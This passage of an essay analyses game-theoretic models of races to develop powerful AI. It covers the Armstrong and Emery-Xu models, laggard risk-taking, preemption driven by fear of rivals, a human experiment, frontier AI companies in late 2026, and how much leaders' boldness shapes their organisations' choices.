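3. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels make no difference.

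For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.8 and then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, teams consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

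Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth es, the difference between winning safely and watching a rival do so. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en)

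If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is x / (en − e + 1), so more capable teams take more precautions. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its advantage Δ over the second team. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, or it can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. The second team is indifferent between these options when s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that safe and still win. In both cases, safety cannot exceed 1.

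The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to show the chance of disaster.

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

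The race is safer when teams' capabilities vary more, because dropping precautions then makes less difference to who wins. Enmity between teams makes it more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. When each team knows only its own capability, only the less capable teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely one of them. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as their own can make the race safer or more dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on the other conditions.

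All the teams in this model have the same enmity and attitude to risk, and judge the danger correctly. The model can therefore show how a race encourages teams to take risks, but not whether it selects for people who like taking them. In equilibrium, the most capable team always wins. When each team knows only its own capability, the winner is also at least as careful as any of its rivals. A race can therefore be very dangerous even when the most capable and most careful team wins.

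### Luck, laggards and teams that stay out

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when m = 2 and 88% when m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to change the result.

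Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are often safer when states know each other's capabilities, unless the race is very decisive. A state may give up if it knows it is far behind, but it may gamble if it only suspects so. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

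A state that is only slightly behind may be the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time and can deploy it before they fully understand it. When enmity is high, a fairly capable laggard cuts corners on safety, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who is close enough to win, but only by taking a short cut. Like the trailing contestants discussed earlier, such a state can take risks without liking risk.

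Making the technology safer can increase the overall danger by encouraging states to deploy it. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 17%, the laggard can hold back in equilibrium, and above 20%, so can the leader. Lowering each attempt's risk from 18% to 16% can therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

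If luck plays no part, inefficient teams may not compete at all. Suppose two teams compete for a $100 billion prize in an all-pay auction, so each spends a random amount between nothing and $100 billion. A third team has to spend twice as much for the same progress. To match what the others achieve with $50 billion, it would have to spend the full value of the prize for a 25% chance of winning. It would lose money on average however much it spent, so a rational team would stay out, although an overconfident one might still enter.

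### Teams that fear disaster less

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, and suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less than democracies do. They find that a democracy chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy.

We can use their model to see how much such a difference matters. Suppose m = 8 and two equally capable states both value victory at 1, a rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Each then chooses a safety level of 50%, and half of all races end in disaster. Now suppose one state is reckless and values a disaster at 0.5, the same as losing. It lowers its safety level to 31%, and the careful state responds by lowering its own to 36%. The reckless state wins 60% of the time, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

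This supports the second premise of the selection claim, that bold contestants win more often than equally able rivals. If the careful state did not respond and kept its safety level at 50%, the reckless state would have a larger advantage, winning 69% of the time. But the careful state does not want to lose, so most of the difference in behaviour between the two disappears.

People who greatly fear a disaster may also rush if they think their rivals are more likely to cause one. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers two players who can each deploy a powerful AI. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each player $100 billion. If there is no disaster, the first to deploy receives the technology's full value. Deployment is profitable on average only if the technology is worth more than $37.5 billion,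 but deploying first is better than letting the rival deploy first if the technology is worth more than $12.5 billion. The cost of a disaster does not affect the lower figure because both players suffer the disaster whoever causes it.

If a player believes that the rival's AI has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, the figure falls to $6.25 billion. If a disaster would cost $200 billion, it falls to zero. The players who fear disaster most therefore have the strongest reason to deploy first. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders who have justified their companies' place in the AI race on the grounds that they would handle the technology more safely than others.

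The companies cannot each be safer than all the others, so some of these beliefs must be wrong. Such mistaken beliefs are overplacement, and they can make even a very risk-averse leader act early, much as in the unilateralist's curse. Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival would otherwise deploy immediately. If waiting gave both players time for more safety research, the harm from a disaster would again be a reason to wait.

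Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether risk tolerance predicts unsafe choices. They had 338 people play in pairs, with each player representing a company developing a technology. In every round, players moved forward one step if they chose Safe and 1.5 steps if they chose Unsafe. From the sixth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the player ahead at the end won a prize.

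Unsafe choices also gave the winner a chance of losing all their earnings from the race. This chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds in the 60% version would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

Because luck played no part in the players' progress, whoever chose Unsafe more often won. The race therefore selected for risk-taking. However, players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not significantly predict how often they chose Unsafe. Players were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

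The researchers had not planned these last comparisons in advance, and the danger in their game affected only the winner. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, which could reflect a lasting trait that the gambling task did not measure. The experiment therefore does not rule out selection for temperament, but it does show that a race can reward unsafe behaviour without noticeably favouring people who like gambles.

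### Victories without disaster

The fourth premise is that the reckless are not eliminated before the end. In a race where one accident can ruin everyone, the reckless may win and then destroy the prize. Suppose a reckless team wins 60% of races and half of its wins end safely, while a careful team wins 40% and nine-tenths of its wins end safely. The reckless team then wins safely in 30% of races and the careful team in 36%, and the other 34% end in disaster. Among victories without disaster, the careful team has 36/66, or 55%, although it loses most races. More generally:

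odds that a safe winner is careful = odds that the careful team wins × ratio of safety levels

Here this ratio is 40/60 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.2. The reversal fails if the reckless team wins more than 64% of races, or if the teams' safety levels are too similar. For example, if 80% of the reckless team's wins ended safely, the careful team would have only 43% of the safe victories. In the earlier example of two states, the careful state has 44%, because it lowers its own safety level to compete. The reversal also doesn't occur until a disaster happens, so if accidents take years to emerge, the reckless winner holds the advantage in the meantime.

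Even when the reversal holds, the danger does not help the careful team. It still wins safely in only 36% of races, and it has the larger share of safe victories only because so many of the reckless team's wins end in disaster. After a safe victory, people might therefore mistake a race that mostly rewarded recklessness for one that rewarded care.

The careful team would benefit if accidents harmed only those who caused them, as in the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where unsafe teams risk losing only their own gains. It could then still win after the reckless team had an accident, whereas a shared disaster leaves nobody to collect the prize. Suppose that whenever the winner in our example has an accident, the other team can carry on and finish, with the same chance of safety as before. The careful team then wins safely in 63% of races and the reckless team in 32%.

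### AI developers in late 2026

Some of these assumptions fit the companies developing the most advanced AI. There are few of them, and no common rule limits their speed. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord commits the signatories to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

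Gan models three identical companies during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not estimates of the actual danger.

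The companies in Gan's model race because they want to beat each other to the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan calculates that competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, since its rivals slow down only part of the way. Because the companies are identical, none of the danger in the model comes from selecting the boldest.

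The incentive to race is not always so strong. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each pause or race in response to the other. If they are tied, both pause when their technology is not too far ahead of what safety research can handle, but race when it is further ahead. One reason is that each further advance beyond that level adds no more danger than the last, and may add less, so a firm that is already far ahead of safety research may add little danger by continuing.

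It is less clear that the prize is a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The size of the winner's advantage, W, also matters in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), where a country receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. Suppose that racing leaves an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, that a disaster is worth 0, and that two equal countries would each win safely half the time if both paused. Pausing together is then worth 1 − W/2 to each. A country that broke the pause could get at most 0.85, even if racing guaranteed victory, so it has no reason to race if W is below 0.3. If its rival is already racing, however, a country that pauses gives up the prize and still faces the danger.

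### Organisations and their leaders

Companies and states compete in these races, and their success depends on much more than their leaders' temperament. By 1944, the United States was spending 0.4% of its national income on the atomic bomb. In a Tullock contest between equals, a leader bold enough to spend 20% more than the rival would raise their organisation's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. An organisation with five times its rival's resources, all committed to the race, would win 83% of the time.

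Suppose an organisation's performance is the sum of its leader's boldness and everything else, such as money, talent and luck. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and everything else has three times the standard deviation of boldness, the organisation with the bolder leader wins a two-way race about 60% of the time.

Sharing decisions further dilutes the influence of a leader's temperament. If an organisation acts on the simple average of the views of five people with unrelated attitudes to risk, its attitude varies only 45% as much as an individual's. The dilution is weaker if the five think alike, perhaps because the leader chose them or because the organisation attracts a certain kind of person. If their attitudes have a correlation of 0.5, the organisation's attitude varies 77% as much as an individual's. But if any one of the five can launch a technology alone, the boldest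 of them determines whether it is launched.

Replacing a bold leader might also change little. The organisation may have chosen that leader because it already wanted to take risks, as companies that made many acquisitions seemed to do. Its board and staff would then still want to take risks under a new leader.

The fifth premise, that the winner's boldness preceded the victory and outlasts it, is harder to test for an organisation than for a person, because an organisation can change its leader after winning but may still keep the habits it formed during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the atomic bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear Germany would lose the war.
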